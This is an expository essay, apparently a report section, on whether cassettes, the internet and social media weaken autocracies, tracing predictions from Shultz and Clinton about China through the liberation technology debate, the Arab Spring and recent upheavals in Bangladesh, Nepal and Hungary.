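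The Shah left in January 1979, and his government fell the next month. The cassettes helped, though nobody has measured by how much. Strikes by oil workers and the army's decision to stop fighting were also important. The cassettes are a good example of people using a cheap technology to break a state monopoly on information. Khomeini's supporters then took over the radio and television stations and closed dozens of newspapers. A referendum in March asked voters only whether they wanted an Islamic Republic, and by the official count 98 percent said yes. The constitution adopted that December gave a senior cleric power over the elected government.

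A cassette is cheap to copy, but like a radio broadcast it has one speaker and many listeners. It therefore amplified Khomeini, the opposition leader who already had the largest following, and he did not want a liberal democracy. In the Harvard speech where he described the dilemma, Shultz also listed Iran among the transitions from tyranny that had gone "badly wrong", but he did not connect the two.

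Inkstick's *Revolutions and Lasting Change, Part II* summarizes research by Jean Lachapelle, Steven Levitsky, Lucan Way and Adam Casey, who found that revolutions tend to produce unusually durable autocracies. New rulers who must create order out of chaos have strong reasons to build institutions that suit an autocracy, such as a disciplined ruling party. This may help explain which communist governments survived 1989. Those in China, Cuba and Vietnam came to power through revolutions, while Soviet troops had installed most of those in Eastern Europe. The Soviet Union doesn't fit this pattern well, since it also began with a revolution but collapsed, though only after almost seventy years.

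Of the 15 countries that emerged from the Soviet Union, only Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania have kept a Free rating from Freedom House since the mid-1990s. Russians had email, fax machines and a largely uncensored press in the 1990s, but Freedom House has rated the country Not Free since its report covering 2004.

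## The internet and the prediction that it would open China

The internet began to reach the general public in the mid-1990s, and American politicians soon repeated Shultz's argument about computers with more confidence. By the end of the decade they were applying it mostly to China, the largest communist state left after 1991, whose government was promoting the internet as a source of economic growth.

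### Predictions from Gore to Clinton

On 21 March 1994 US Vice President Al Gore told a conference of the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, that a worldwide information network would bring "a new Athenian Age of democracy". He thought that democracy worked by combining the judgments of millions of informed citizens and that the network would let far more people take part. He added that people must be free to speak and vote, so his argument applied best to countries that already allowed this.

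John Perry Barlow, a former lyricist for the Grateful Dead, left out that condition. In his "Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace", dated 8 February 1996, he told governments that the online world was "naturally independent of the tyrannies" they sought to impose, a passage that Kalathil and Boas quote. He was mainly angry about a new American law against indecency online, but he also named China among the countries putting guard posts on the borders of cyberspace, which he expected to keep liberty out only "for a small time".

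In a Republican primary debate on 6 December 1999, Gary Bauer asked his rival George W. Bush, then governor of Texas, why he wanted to admit a Chinese government that persecuted its people to the World Trade Organization (WTO). Bush replied that trade would strengthen Chinese entrepreneurs and that Bauer would be amazed at "how soon democracy will come", according to the American Presidency Project's transcript. He then asked the audience to imagine how freedom would spread if the internet took hold in China. Later in the debate, Bauer said, "Trade with China is changing us more than it's changing China."

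President Clinton (2000) gave the fullest version of this prediction in *Remarks at the Paul H. Nitze School of Advanced International Studies* on 8 March 2000, while asking Congress to make normal trade relations with China permanent. He applied the dictator's dilemma to foreign competition, which China's leaders both needed and feared. He predicted that WTO membership would shrink the state firms that had employed most people, housed them and run their shops, leaving the party with fewer ways to control people. Cheap phones and computers would help, and "liberty will spread by cell phone and cable modem". He compared the Chinese government's crackdown on the internet to trying "to nail Jell-O to the wall".

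Clinton hedged more than people remember, saying that WTO membership would not create a free society overnight or guarantee political reform. A week earlier, in *President Clinton March 1 Remarks on China WTO/NTR Debate* (2000), he had admitted that nobody knew what China would be like in 20 years. But he also said that in a knowledge economy, innovation and political empowerment would "inevitably go hand in hand", and he attached no conditions or date to this claim. At about the same time, the journalist Robert Wright wrote that resistance to the internet's political logic would probably be futile "within a decade or two".

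### Early dissent

*Dictatorships in the Digital Age* (Drake, Kalathil and Boas, 2000), published seven months after Clinton's speech, called this kind of reasoning a leap of faith because nobody who used it explained the steps between citizens going online and a government giving way. The paper looked instead at what was happening on the Chinese internet. The spiritual movement Falun Gong used email to organize a large protest in Beijing, and the authorities then shut its websites in China and blocked those abroad. After American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, chat rooms filled with anger at the West. Internet entrepreneurs, whom Bush expected to want democracy, were hiring monitors known as "Big Mamas" to police their bulletin boards. Foreign investors stayed quiet about politics because they needed the government's approval.

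Kalathil and Boas extended this work to eight countries in their 2003 book. They found that some uses of the internet challenged authoritarian governments while others helped them, for example by improving public services or carrying propaganda. They concluded that the internet was not necessarily a threat to authoritarian rule, though it might contribute to change later.

They studied only governments that were still in power. This left out Indonesia, where students had used email to coordinate the protests that helped bring down President Suharto in 1998. Their sample therefore could not show how often the internet helps topple a regime. Two of the eight governments later gave way. In Egypt, which had placed no real restrictions on the internet, mass protests forced out the president in 2011. Burma, which had allowed very little internet access, began a political opening the same year,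 before most Burmese had a phone. The army ended that opening with a coup in 2021.

The law professors Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu attacked Barlow's premise in *Who Controls the Internet?* (2006). A network may cross borders, but its users, cables, companies and bank accounts are each in some country. A government that can't reach a foreign publisher can threaten the local firms that connect readers to it. In 2000 a French court ordered the American company Yahoo to keep French users out of its auctions of Nazi memorabilia. Yahoo said it could not tell where its users were, but experts told the court it could identify most of the French ones. Yahoo, which risked losing assets in France, soon banned the items.

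China used the same kind of pressure for different purposes. The journalist Shi Tao emailed someone abroad an official instruction on how to cover the anniversary of the Tiananmen killings. Yahoo gave the authorities account information that helped identify him, and in 2005 a court sentenced him to ten years in prison.

### Filtering, liability and registration

State-owned carriers run the cables that link China to the rest of the world, so foreign traffic passes through a few gateways. Filtering equipment there checks requests against lists of banned sites and words. When someone requests a blocked site, the filter may return a false address, discard the traffic, or send both computers a forged message that ends the connection, so the failure can look like an ordinary network fault to the user.

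A virtual private network (VPN) gets around this by sending the request through an encrypted connection to a computer abroad. The authorities block unauthorized VPNs and punish some of their users, according to Freedom House's *China* report for 2024. Henan Province has since added a second filter of its own.

The Chinese government makes companies do most of the censoring. Drake and colleagues describe rules issued in 2000 that required internet companies to hold licences and made them responsible for the content of their sites. Companies also had to keep records of everything posted and everyone who had connected in the previous 60 days. A firm that could lose its licence over one post has good reason to delete anything doubtful without waiting for an order. In his Jell-O comparison, Clinton assumed that the state would have to catch each message itself.

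China has also required people to register for internet services under their real names since at least 2012, according to Vesteinsson's *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (2026). Registration makes it easy to punish a few people as a warning to the rest. Early targets of such punishment were Lin Hai, who sent a list of email addresses to a pro-democracy magazine, and Huang Qi, who ran a human rights website. In August 2024 the authorities cut off the journalist Gao Yu's home and mobile internet because of what she had written online, according to Freedom House's *China* report for 2025.

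### Which posts the censors delete

In *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013), the political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts worked out what Chinese censors were looking for. They downloaded millions of posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese sites in 2011, before the censors could reach them, and checked which ones disappeared. About 13 percent did, mostly within a day.

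Posts that bitterly criticized the government were no more likely to be deleted than posts that praised it. Censors concentrated on bursts of discussion about events that might bring crowds together, and deleted supportive and critical posts alike. After the nuclear accident at Fukushima in Japan, people in Zhejiang Province rushed to buy salt because of a rumor that iodized salt protected against radiation. The censors deleted posts about it, even though the rumor had nothing to do with the Communist Party. King, Pan and Roberts confirmed the pattern in 2014 by writing their own posts, submitting them to 100 sites at random times and seeing which ones appeared.

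The leadership probably tolerates complaints partly because it can learn from them which local officials are failing. However, Dimitar Gueorguiev and Edmund Malesky argued in 2019 that much of the surviving criticism came in response to official requests for comments on draft policies, so it may not show how censors treat unsolicited criticism.

The evidence is also more than a decade old. The downloaded posts date from 2011, and the experiment took place in 2013, Xi Jinping's first full year as party leader. Freedom House found in its 2024 report that censors were systematically removing criticism of the government. In 2026 they blocked posts and news reports about flash floods in Tibet, according to Civicus Monitor's October *China* update. The party does not tolerate open discussion of sensitive issues, according to the UK Home Office's *Country policy and information note* (2026). The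 tolerance that King, Pan and Roberts measured was probably a policy of that period, which the party could withdraw.

### Flooding and distraction

The Chinese government also writes posts itself. Many people believed that it paid a "50 Cent Party" of commenters to argue with its critics. In 2017 King, Pan and Roberts published a study of leaked emails from the internet propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district in Jiangxi Province. The emails contained tens of thousands of posts written for the government, and nearly all the identifiable writers worked for government offices.

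The people who wrote the Chinese government's fabricated online posts hardly ever argued with anyone. They praised China, the party and revolutionary heroes, usually in bursts when protest seemed possible. King, Pan and Roberts estimated that the government fabricated about 448 million posts a year nationwide. They extrapolated that total from a single district, so it is much less certain than their finding about the posts' purpose. Cheerful posts may keep readers from noticing a discussion without drawing attention to it, as deleting it might.

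### What students did with an uncensored internet

Flooding works only if readers don't look for something else. Bush and Clinton had assumed that Chinese people would seek out foreign news once they could reach it. The economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang tested this in *The Impact of Media Censorship: 1984 or Brave New World?* (2019). They followed about 1,800 students at universities in Beijing for 18 months. Some got free access to a tool for bypassing censorship, and others got nothing.

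Nearly half of the students offered the tool did not use it, and almost none of those who used it spent time on blocked foreign news sites. Chen and Yang also temporarily gave some of the students with access small rewards for answering quizzes about stories in the Chinese edition of *The New York Times*. Those students began to read foreign news and kept reading it after the rewards stopped. They came to know more about censored events, trusted the government less, were more pessimistic about the economy, and were more likely to plan to leave China.

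The students had therefore undervalued uncensored news because they had little experience of it. They passed on little of what they learned to their roommates. Chen and Yang put their estimates into a simple model and concluded that China's censorship could survive even if a large number of citizens gained free access.

Students in Beijing are an educated elite, and other people might be even less curious or have more to complain about. The students may have avoided foreign news partly out of fear, though those who started reading it continued. The experiment could not show what would happen if the whole country gained access at once, because people would then know that everyone else could read the same story.

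Demand for blocked sites can also rise suddenly. When China blocked Instagram during the Hong Kong protests of 2014, many users got VPNs to keep using it. William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts found in 2018 that these people then went on to use Twitter and Facebook, which China had blocked for years. Censorship seems to work best when it blocks services that people have not yet used.

### The internet in other autocracies

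China might be an exception because its government is unusually rich and capable. In 2001 the political scientist Pippa Norris compared 179 countries and found that those with more internet users per person had better Freedom House ratings. Kalathil and Boas point out that the link disappeared when she controlled for economic development.

In *Empowering Activists or Autocrats?* (2015), Espen Geelmuyden Rød and Nils Weidmann studied autocracies over time. The governments that most wanted to prevent independent public debate were more likely to introduce the internet, the opposite of what we would expect if they feared it. Rød and Weidmann also tested whether countries moved towards democracy as more of their people went online, and found no effect.

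This counts against Clinton's "inevitably", but it doesn't prove that the internet never matters. Autocracies rarely become democracies, so less than two decades of data contain few cases to learn from. An average of zero could also result from the internet helping the opposition in some countries and the police in others. Rød and Weidmann described their findings as only moderate support for the view that the internet is a tool of repression.

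### Freedom on the Net

Freedom House's annual *Freedom on the Net* report scores countries from 0 to 100 on access to the internet, limits on content and violations of users' rights. China scored 9 in the 2026 edition, the same as the year before, with 2 of 35 points for content, 7 of 25 for access and 0 of 40 for users' rights. Iran, China and Myanmar were the worst environments for internet freedom, and Estonia was the freest.

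Vesteinsson reports that global internet freedom fell for the sixteenth year in a row, with declines in 16 of the 38 countries assessed and gains in 8. In the previous edition, Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2025* (2025), 27 of 72 countries had declined and 17 had gained. Hendrix and Jahangir (2026) note in *Age Checks, AI Regulation and Censorship Put Internet Freedom Under Pressure* that only 9.1 percent of the world's internet users live in countries that Freedom House rates Free. This share is hard to compare with earlier ones because Freedom House paused its coverage of 34 countries in 2026, and people in free countries it no longer assesses do not count towards the total.

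The largest gains in 2026 were in Bangladesh, where an uprising removed Sheikh Hasina in 2024, and the Gambia, which has improved steadily since it removed Yahya Jammeh almost a decade ago. In both countries the internet became freer after a change of government.

### Commerce, local officials and the cost of control

Clinton was right about the spread of the technology. He expected China to have more than 20 million internet addresses by the end of 2000, and it now has over 1.1 billion internet users and one of the world's largest online retail markets. The state also withdrew from people's lives much as he described. Most workers in Chinese cities no longer work for the government, and most families own their homes. The failure of his prediction therefore can't be blamed on unmet economic conditions. Drake and colleagues had warned in 2000 that a contented business class might not push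 for reform, and that people might credit the government for economic growth.

The internet also helped expose misconduct by local officials. In 2003 police in Guangzhou detained Sun Zhigang, a young graphic designer, for lacking a residence permit, and he died after being beaten in custody. A newspaper report on his death spread online and caused so much anger that the central government abolished that system of detention within months. In 2012 internet users collected photographs of a safety official in Shaanxi Province wearing different expensive watches, and a court later jailed him for corruption.

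These were real gains for ordinary people, but they may also have strengthened the party. Kalathil and Boas had pointed out that exposing corruption can help a regime if people see an honest central government punishing crooked local ones. Bei Qin, David Strömberg and Yanhui Wu (2017), in *Why Does China Allow Freer Social Media?*, found very large numbers of posts about protests and corruption on Sina Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter. The posts were useful for predicting protests and identifying corrupt officials, which gives the leadership a reason to allow them. Clinton's own speech included an early example of this reasoning. A party official in the city of Shenyang said the authorities had to give the masses a say "in order to improve social control". Clinton took this as a sign that freedom was spreading, but the official's explanation has proved more accurate.

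Controlling the internet has also been expensive, as the predictors expected. Chinese companies pay large staffs to delete posts, and the strict rules of 2000 threatened to put off investors. Google stopped censoring its Chinese search results in 2010 and moved the service to Hong Kong, so scientists and businesses in China lost easy access to the world's leading search engine.

Governments that began controlling the internet later have caused more disruption in doing so. Iran cut most of its people off from the internet for about 88 days in 2026, during the war with the United States and Israel. It then let providers sell access to the global internet at five times the usual price to customers who agreed to surveillance. Russia drew up a list of approved services that were supposed to keep working during shutdowns, but Vesteinsson notes that users could not reach some of them in May 2026.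 China has mostly avoided such crude measures because it developed filters and domestic alternatives while few of its people were online, though it cut off the region of Xinjiang for about ten months after riots there in 2009.

### Whether the prediction was only early

Someone could still argue that Clinton and Bush were right but early, since Clinton set no deadline. Wright's longer deadline passed around 2020, and three decades have passed since Barlow wrote of a "small time."

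If the process were just slow, some of its middle steps should be visible by now. Clinton expected the internet and private business to spread, the state to lose its means of control, and people to demand a greater say. The internet and private business did spread, on a huge scale. The state lost only some of its means of control, because the party stopped being people's landlord and employer but gained new power over the companies that carry their messages and payments. The local elections that Clinton called a first step have not led to competitive elections for national office, and Freedom House describes the regime as increasingly repressive in recent years.

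Defenders of the prediction might also say that China would be even more repressive without the internet. Nobody can observe what China would be like without it, and Rød and Weidmann's comparison of autocracies shows no sign of such a benefit elsewhere.

If the Communist Party fell in 2040, this would vindicate Clinton only if the internet had helped in roughly the way he described, since a debt crisis or a lost war could also bring it down. His mechanism has some support. The students in Chen and Yang's experiment changed their minds about the government after reading uncensored news for a while, though it took paid quizzes to get them started.

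## Social media, protest and the liberation technology debate

Clinton and Bush expected the internet to change China by giving people uncensored news. Around 2009 the argument shifted to organizing. People under a dictatorship may already know that their rulers are corrupt but stay home because protesting alone is dangerous. Phones and social networks might let them find out that thousands of others are ready to protest.

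In June 2009 huge crowds in Tehran protested against an election result they believed the government had faked, and Western commentators called the protests a Twitter revolution. The US State Department asked Twitter to postpone maintenance so Iranians could keep posting. In January 2010 Hillary Clinton, the secretary of state, announced that promoting "internet freedom" abroad would be part of American foreign policy. Over the next two years Larry Diamond, Clay Shirky, Malcolm Gladwell and Evgeny Morozov argued about what the new tools could do.

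### Diamond's conditional case

*Liberation Technology* (Diamond 2010) defined its title term as any information and communication technology that *can* expand political, social and economic freedom. Diamond, a political scientist at Stanford, called technology "merely a tool, open to both noble and nefarious purposes", and noted that people had once expected the telegraph to bring world peace. He wrote that China, Belarus and Iran had learned to filter the internet and identify dissidents, were sharing their methods, and could buy equipment from Western companies. He expected political organization and strategy to determine the outcome, though he is often remembered as the optimist because he gave the debate its slogan.

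Diamond's most careful example was Malaysia, where the ruling coalition dominated newspapers and broadcasting but left the internet fairly free. In 1999 two journalists spent about $9,000 of their own money to start an online newspaper, *Malaysiakini*. It soon became famous for revealing that an established paper had cropped the jailed opposition leader, Anwar Ibrahim, out of a group photograph. By 2008 it was the country's most visited news site, and in that year's election the coalition lost its two-thirds majority for the first time since independence. Diamond thought Malaysia might be close to a democratic breakthrough, but said if one came, the main causes would be an effective opposition and the government's blunders.

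That forecast has held up well. The coalition lost power in 2018 after a huge corruption scandal and a split in its leadership, and Anwar became prime minister in 2022.

Diamond's theory was conditional, but some of his forecasts were not, and he was less careful about Iran. He wrote that the internet had given Iranians the awareness and ability to mobilize "that will eventually bring down autocracy", with no date or conditions. In an earlier book, quoted in *Is There a Link Between Digital Media and Good Governance?* (Myers, 2013), he said that Iran and China could well become democracies within a generation.

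### Shirky and Gladwell on the cost of organizing

Shirky, who taught new media at New York University, gave the clearest explanation of how the tools might work. Armies, companies and ruling parties can coordinate their members because they have managers who give orders. A loose crowd has no managers, so it used to struggle to agree on a time and place. Shirky (2011), in *The Political Power of Social Media*, argued that text messages and social networks make this coordination so easy that the crowd can do without managers.

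He described the protests that began in Manila on 17 January 2001, after allies of President Joseph Estrada in the Philippine Congress voted to set aside evidence at his impeachment trial. Within two hours, thousands of people had gathered on a main avenue, many of them after receiving the text message "Go 2 EDSA. Wear blk." Filipinos sent close to seven million texts that week. More than a million people joined the protests, and by 20 January Estrada was out of office.

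Shirky thought the tools also create "shared awareness", in which people know what others know. McMillan and Zoido thought such knowledge made television so dangerous to Peru's government. Shirky also borrowed the Harvard researcher Ethan Zuckerman's "cute cat theory", which holds that a government can easily ban a tool made for dissidents, but that banning the site where everyone shares pictures of cats angers people who had no interest in politics. When Bahrain blocked Google Earth to hide a map of land the royal family had taken, far more people learned of the map because of the ban, and the government lifted the ban after four days.

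Shirky admitted that protesters who used these tools had failed in Belarus in 2006, Iran in 2009 and Thailand in 2010. He judged that the tools "probably do not hurt in the short run", might help over decades, and helped most where public debate already limited the government. The successes he cited fit that last condition closely. The Philippines and Spain were already democracies, so protests there could change the government but not make the country democratic. Shirky credited text-message protests with ousting Spanish Prime Minister José María Aznar in 2004, but Aznar had already decided to retire, and his party lost an election that was due that weekend.

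Gladwell, a journalist at *The New Yorker*, doubted that easier coordination was what protesters needed. The Wilson Quarterly's *Tweeting Toward Freedom?* (2011) summarizes his argument. In 1960 four Black students sat down at a whites-only lunch counter in Greensboro, North Carolina, knowing that they might be attacked. They were two pairs of college roommates, and three had gone to high school together. Gladwell thought that people take such risks because of "strong ties" to close friends, and that successful movements also need discipline and a hierarchy. Facebook offers "weak ties" to acquaintances, which are good for spreading news and for small favors. More than a million people had joined a Facebook page about the killing in Darfur, and few did anything else.

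Shirky replied that this was true but beside the point, because committed people could use the tools too. Gladwell then asked whether earlier revolutions had ever been held back by a shortage of communication tools. The history of Iran's cassettes supports both men, since cheap copying helped Khomeini, but he already had a network of mosques.

### Morozov on surveillance, propaganda and distraction

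Morozov was born in Belarus and spent about three years training bloggers and activists across the former Soviet Union. Speaking about his new book, *The Net Delusion*, Morozov (2011) said that during this work he had watched governments learn to pay bloggers to defend them, attack opponents' websites until the owners gave up, and study social networks to see who knew whom. He added that most people in these countries went online to escape from politics. He cited East Germans who watched Western soap operas and were less likely to apply to leave the country.

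He also predicted that governments would tailor censorship to each person. Banning the same websites for everyone hurts a country's economy. A government that could tell investment bankers from human rights activists by their online friends and reading habits could give the bankers full access and the activists almost none, which would solve the dictator's dilemma. In 2026 Iran sold wider internet access to customers who accepted surveillance. This was a crude version of the idea, though it sorted people by payment and registration instead of by their friends.

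In December 2011 Morozov spoke at Stanford, where Diamond introduced him. According to The Stanford Daily's *Morozov probes Internet’s role in new democracies* (2011), he contrasted two views of technology. The instrumental view, which he attributed to both Gladwell and Shirky, treats the internet as a neutral tool. The ecological view, which he favored, holds that the internet changes the setting in which politics happens, including who takes part and what they think protest is for.

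That was unfair to Shirky, who had also rejected an "instrumental" approach, his term for the State Department's plan to fund software for reaching blocked Western sites. Shirky called his own view "environmental" and wanted to judge the tools by their effect on public debate over many years, much as Morozov did. Their real disagreement was over whether citizens or the police gain more from the change. Myers quotes Shirky admitting that he had explained how the tools help citizens act together but neglected how visible protest helps a government respond. "I stand corrected", he wrote, though he still expected citizens to gain more.

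Anya Schiffrin, reviewing the book for The American Prospect, thought it was perhaps too pessimistic and said it was hard to find an enthusiast who believed the internet alone was enough. Within weeks, Wael Ghonim, a Google marketing manager who ran the Facebook page that called for Egypt's first protests, expressed that belief. After the president fell, he said that the way to liberate a people was to give them the internet. In a 2015 talk, he said he had been wrong.

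### Iran in 2009

Hardly any Iranians used Twitter in 2009. *Blogs and Bullets* (Aday, Farrell et al., 2010), a report for the United States Institute of Peace, cites a count of about 8,500 users who gave their location as Iran that May, and an estimate that fewer than 100 were active during the election. The National's *How Twitter is being used in Iran* reported a later count of 19,235, but by then sympathizers abroad were changing their location to Tehran to confuse the police. *There Was No Twitter Revolution Inside Iran* (Sides, 2010) quotes the journalist Golnaz Esfandiari, who knew the people behind three prominent accounts about the protests. They were in the United States, Turkey and Switzerland, and the one in Switzerland specialized in urging people to take to the streets.

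Text messaging was far more useful for organizing than Twitter, so the Iranian government shut it down for two weeks. When the defeated candidate, Mir Hossein Mousavi, called for protests on 25 June, his call went out on Twitter and on the Persian services of the BBC and Voice of America, and nobody can say which source people acted on. Aday and colleagues concluded that Twitter's effect on the protests was "almost certainly extremely modest". Twitter mattered more abroad, where broadcasters relied on videos that Iranians had uploaded.

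Morozov said state news agencies posted protesters' own photographs with unidentified faces circled in red and asked the public to name them. According to Diamond, interrogators tortured dissidents for their email passwords.

During the protests Shirky tweeted that Tehran felt like "Leipzig 1989", a comparison Morozov quoted in Dissent's *Iran* (2009). Security forces let the crowd march in Leipzig but opened fire in Tehran. Mahmoud Ahmadinejad kept the presidency, and in 2011 the authorities put Mousavi under house arrest.

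### Tunisia and Egypt

On 17 December 2010 a Tunisian street vendor, Mohamed Bouazizi, set himself on fire after an official confiscated his goods. State media ignored the protests that followed, but residents filmed them and posted the videos on Facebook, where the satellite channel Al Jazeera found them and broadcast them to the whole country. Local branches of the national trade union organized strikes. President Zine el-Abidine Ben Ali fled on 14 January, after the army declined to rescue him.

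In Egypt, Ghonim used his Facebook page, named after a young man whom police had beaten to death, to invite people to protest on 25 January. Crowds occupied Tahrir Square in Cairo for 18 days, and President Hosni Mubarak resigned on 11 February.

*Social Media and the Decision to Participate in Political Protest* (Tufekci and Wilson, 2012) provides the best evidence about how the protesters used these tools. It reports a survey, begun less than two weeks after Mubarak resigned, with 1,050 usable responses from people who had been in Tahrir Square. Of these, 92 percent had used satellite television to follow or communicate about the protests, 82 percent the phone, 51 percent Facebook and 13 percent Twitter. Most had first heard of the protests from someone they knew, face to face, by phone or on Facebook, rather than from broadcasters.

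About 36 percent had come on the first day, when the risk was greatest because nobody knew how many others would appear. After controlling for other differences, Tufekci and Wilson found that social media users had much higher odds of having come that day, while satellite television users had lower odds. This supports Shirky's mechanism, since a protest needs a first wave before cautious people will join it.

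The survey's interviewers first approached people in the street, but interruptions and the interviewees' anxiety made this impractical, so they asked each participant to suggest others. Nobody knows how well the sample represents the crowd. Everyone in it had protested, so the survey cannot show whether Facebook users were more likely to protest than other Egyptians. People who were already keen on politics may also have been quicker to join both Facebook and the protest. The sample was certainly unusual, because about half of it used Facebook, compared with around four million of Egypt's roughly 80 million people.

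This evidence also gives some support to Gladwell's view. Many leading activists had been meeting in person for years, at workshops and bloggers' conferences in Cairo, Beirut and Berlin. The April 6th movement, one of the main groups, began as a campaign to support a strike. However, two-thirds of the protesters in the sample had never been to a protest before, and many heard about this one from friends on Facebook, so online ties are not necessarily weak.

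Mubarak's government cut off the internet on 28 January and restored it five days later. The political scientist Navid Hassanpour argued that this spread the unrest, because people who could no longer follow events from home went out to see for themselves. The cute cat theory would predict this effect. But organizers had already called for large protests after Friday prayers that day, so it is hard to tell how many extra people the shutdown brought out.

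Between January 2011 and February 2012, the rulers of Tunisia, Egypt, Libya and Yemen fell. Only Tunisia became a democracy. Libya and Yemen went through civil wars, as did Syria, and Bahrain's monarchy crushed its protests with help from Saudi troops. Aday and colleagues had warned in 2010 against studying only the places where new media seemed to work. Protesters in all these countries had phones and Facebook, but the outcomes depended far more on whether soldiers would shoot and who was ready to govern than on the technology.

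Egypt's young protesters were not ready for elections. The *Wilson Quarterly* reports that in March 2011 one of them told *The New York Times* they were still looking for a name for a party. The Muslim Brotherhood, which had been building local branches since 1928, won nearly half the seats in the first parliament after the uprising and then the presidency. In July 2013, after further mass protests, the army under Abdel Fattah el-Sisi overthrew the elected president. The next month security forces killed more than 800 people in one day. Sisi has been president since 2014, and the state is at least as repressive as it was under Mubarak.

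Freedom House rated Tunisia Free for the years 2014 to 2020. In 2021 its elected president, Kais Saied, suspended parliament and began to rule by decree. Tunisia's democracy lasted as long as it did partly because, when it nearly collapsed in 2013, the country's main trade union was strong enough to bring rival parties to an agreement.

### Phones in Africa and VK in Russia

Studies that compare many places can separate a technology's effect from other causes of protest better than studies of a single uprising can. Marco Manacorda and Andrea Tesei (2020) mapped mobile phone coverage and protests across Africa from 1998 to 2012, in squares about 55 kilometers wide. Companies may build masts first in busy, restless places, so Manacorda and Tesei used lightning as an instrumental variable. Frequent lightning damages equipment and slows the spread of coverage, and it is unlikely to affect protests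 in any other way.

They found that phones increased protest when the economy was doing badly. People with coverage reacted more strongly to a downturn and to other people's decisions to protest. Phones therefore amplified a grievance that had another cause. They stated and measured the condition under which phones had this effect, which is rare in this literature.

The effect extends beyond peaceful protest. Jan Pierskalla and Florian Hollenbach found in 2013 that African areas with phone coverage had more organized political violence. In Iraq, by contrast, Jacob Shapiro and Nils Weidmann found that new phone masts reduced insurgent attacks, probably because civilians could safely inform on the insurgents.

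Ruben Enikolopov, Alexey Makarin and Maria Petrova (2020) studied whether VK, a Russian social network similar to Facebook, brought people out to the protests that followed allegations of fraud in the December 2011 parliamentary election. VK's founder, Pavel Durov, had studied at a university in St Petersburg, and his fellow students were among the first users and invited their friends at home. Cities that happened to send students to the university while Durov was there therefore got VK earlier than cities that sent them a few years before or after.

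A 10 percent increase in a city's VK users raised the probability of a protest there by about 4.6 percentage points and the number of protesters by 19 percent. Support for the government was higher where VK had spread further, so the network had not made people more critical. Cities whose users were split between VK and Facebook had fewer protests, as one would expect if VK encouraged protest by bringing people together on one network. These findings are the strongest evidence for Shirky's view that access to conversation matters more than access to information.

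The protests did not change the government. Vladimir Putin won the presidential election the following March, and parliament soon raised the fines for unauthorized protest. Durov left VK in 2014, saying that Kremlin allies had gained control of it. In 2021 companies linked to Gazprom, which had taken over the television channel NTV twenty years earlier, acquired a controlling stake in VK.

### Why quick mobilization may leave movements weak

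Zeynep Tufekci, the sociologist who co-wrote the study of the Tahrir protesters, later explained why movements that grow so fast often achieve so little. In *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017), she still held that digital tools matter at every stage of a protest, most of all when a movement is forming. But she thought the tedious work the tools replace had been valuable in itself.

The organizers of the 1963 March on Washington spent months arranging buses, loudspeakers and lunches for about 250,000 people, and in the process learned to make decisions together, settle quarrels and trust each other. The march showed politicians that its organizers could do other difficult things, such as running a boycott or turning out voters. A crowd of the same size that forms in three days through Facebook is much weaker evidence of that ability. It often cannot choose negotiators or change its tactics, so it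 keeps returning to the same square until people get tired or the police clear it. In 2013, when the Turkish government offered to talk to the protesters occupying Gezi Park in Istanbul, nobody had clear authority to speak for them.

Morozov had made a similar argument at Stanford, claiming that Egypt's decentralized movements had wasted up to ten months by not building parties. Aday and colleagues had also noted that a movement without leaders is easy to divide. But organization did not guarantee survival, since the Brotherhood had the best organization in Egypt and the army still destroyed it in a summer.

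Erica Chenoweth, a political scientist at Harvard, has collected data on mass campaigns to overthrow a government or win independence, and the data fit Tufekci's account. In a 2020 article, Chenoweth reported that about 65 percent of nonviolent campaigns had succeeded in the 1990s, compared with fewer than 34 percent of those since 2010. Average peak participation also fell, from 2.7 percent of the population in the 1990s to 1.3 percent after 2010. Chenoweth blamed the lower success rate on smaller crowds, too much reliance on street demonstrations instead of strikes, leaderless organizing online, and governments that had learned to respond.

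The fall in success rates coincided with the spread of social media, but this is weak evidence that social media caused it. Armed campaigns, which do not depend on Facebook events, also became much less successful, with only 8 percent succeeding after 2010. Easier organizing can itself lower the success rate by adding campaigns that would not otherwise have started. Suppose that 20 campaigns start in one decade and 60 percent succeed, bringing down 12 governments. If cheap phones help 40 start in the next decade and 35 percent succeed, 14 governments fall, although the success rate has nearly halved. Chenoweth did count more nonviolent campaigns in the 2010s than in any earlier decade.

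### Bangladesh, Nepal and Hungary

Governments have kept advancing in what Diamond called a technological race. In *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, Feldstein and Joshi (2026) report that the average country's digital repression score, which covers surveillance, censorship, shutdowns and disinformation, rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025. They also credit phones and social media with helping to remove leaders in Bangladesh, Nepal and Hungary.

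In July 2024 students in Bangladesh protested against a quota that reserved government jobs for veterans' families. Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina's government cut off the internet for days and sent in the police, and the United Nations later estimated that as many as 1,400 people had died. The protests grew anyway, and Hasina fled on 5 August, after the army would no longer enforce her curfew. An interim government banned the activities of her party, the Awami League. In the election of February 2026 the Bangladesh Nationalist Party, the League's old rival, won easily, while the new party student leaders had founded took only a few seats.

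The clearest test of the cute cat theory came in Nepal, where the government blocked 26 platforms, including Facebook, YouTube and WhatsApp, on 4 September 2025 because they had not registered with the authorities. Young people were already angry about videos of politicians' children showing off their wealth. On 8 September police killed 19 protesters. The government lifted the ban that night, but crowds burned the parliament building the next day, and Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli resigned. Thousands of protesters then used the chat service Discord to debate who should lead an interim government. Their choice, the retired chief justice Sushila Karki, took office with a mandate to hold an election within six months. Nepal already had competitive elections, so the protests removed a government without changing the type of regime.

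In Hungary, Viktor Orbán had governed since 2010, and his allies controlled most news outlets. In February 2024, after a scandal over a pardon in a child abuse case, a former insider named Péter Magyar accused the government of corruption in an interview on the YouTube channel Partizán. The interview drew more than two million views in a country of fewer than ten million people. Magyar could reach voters online without the government's media, but he also did the slow work that Tufekci describes. He took over a small party, Tisza, toured towns and villages for two years, and encouraged supporters to form local groups. Tisza defeated Orbán's party, Fidesz, in the April 2026 election.

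Most Hungarian adults already used Facebook when Fidesz won the 2018 and 2022 elections. The technology had hardly changed by 2026, but the economy had stagnated and the opposition had a candidate with a party behind him.

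## The later claim that social media undermines democracy

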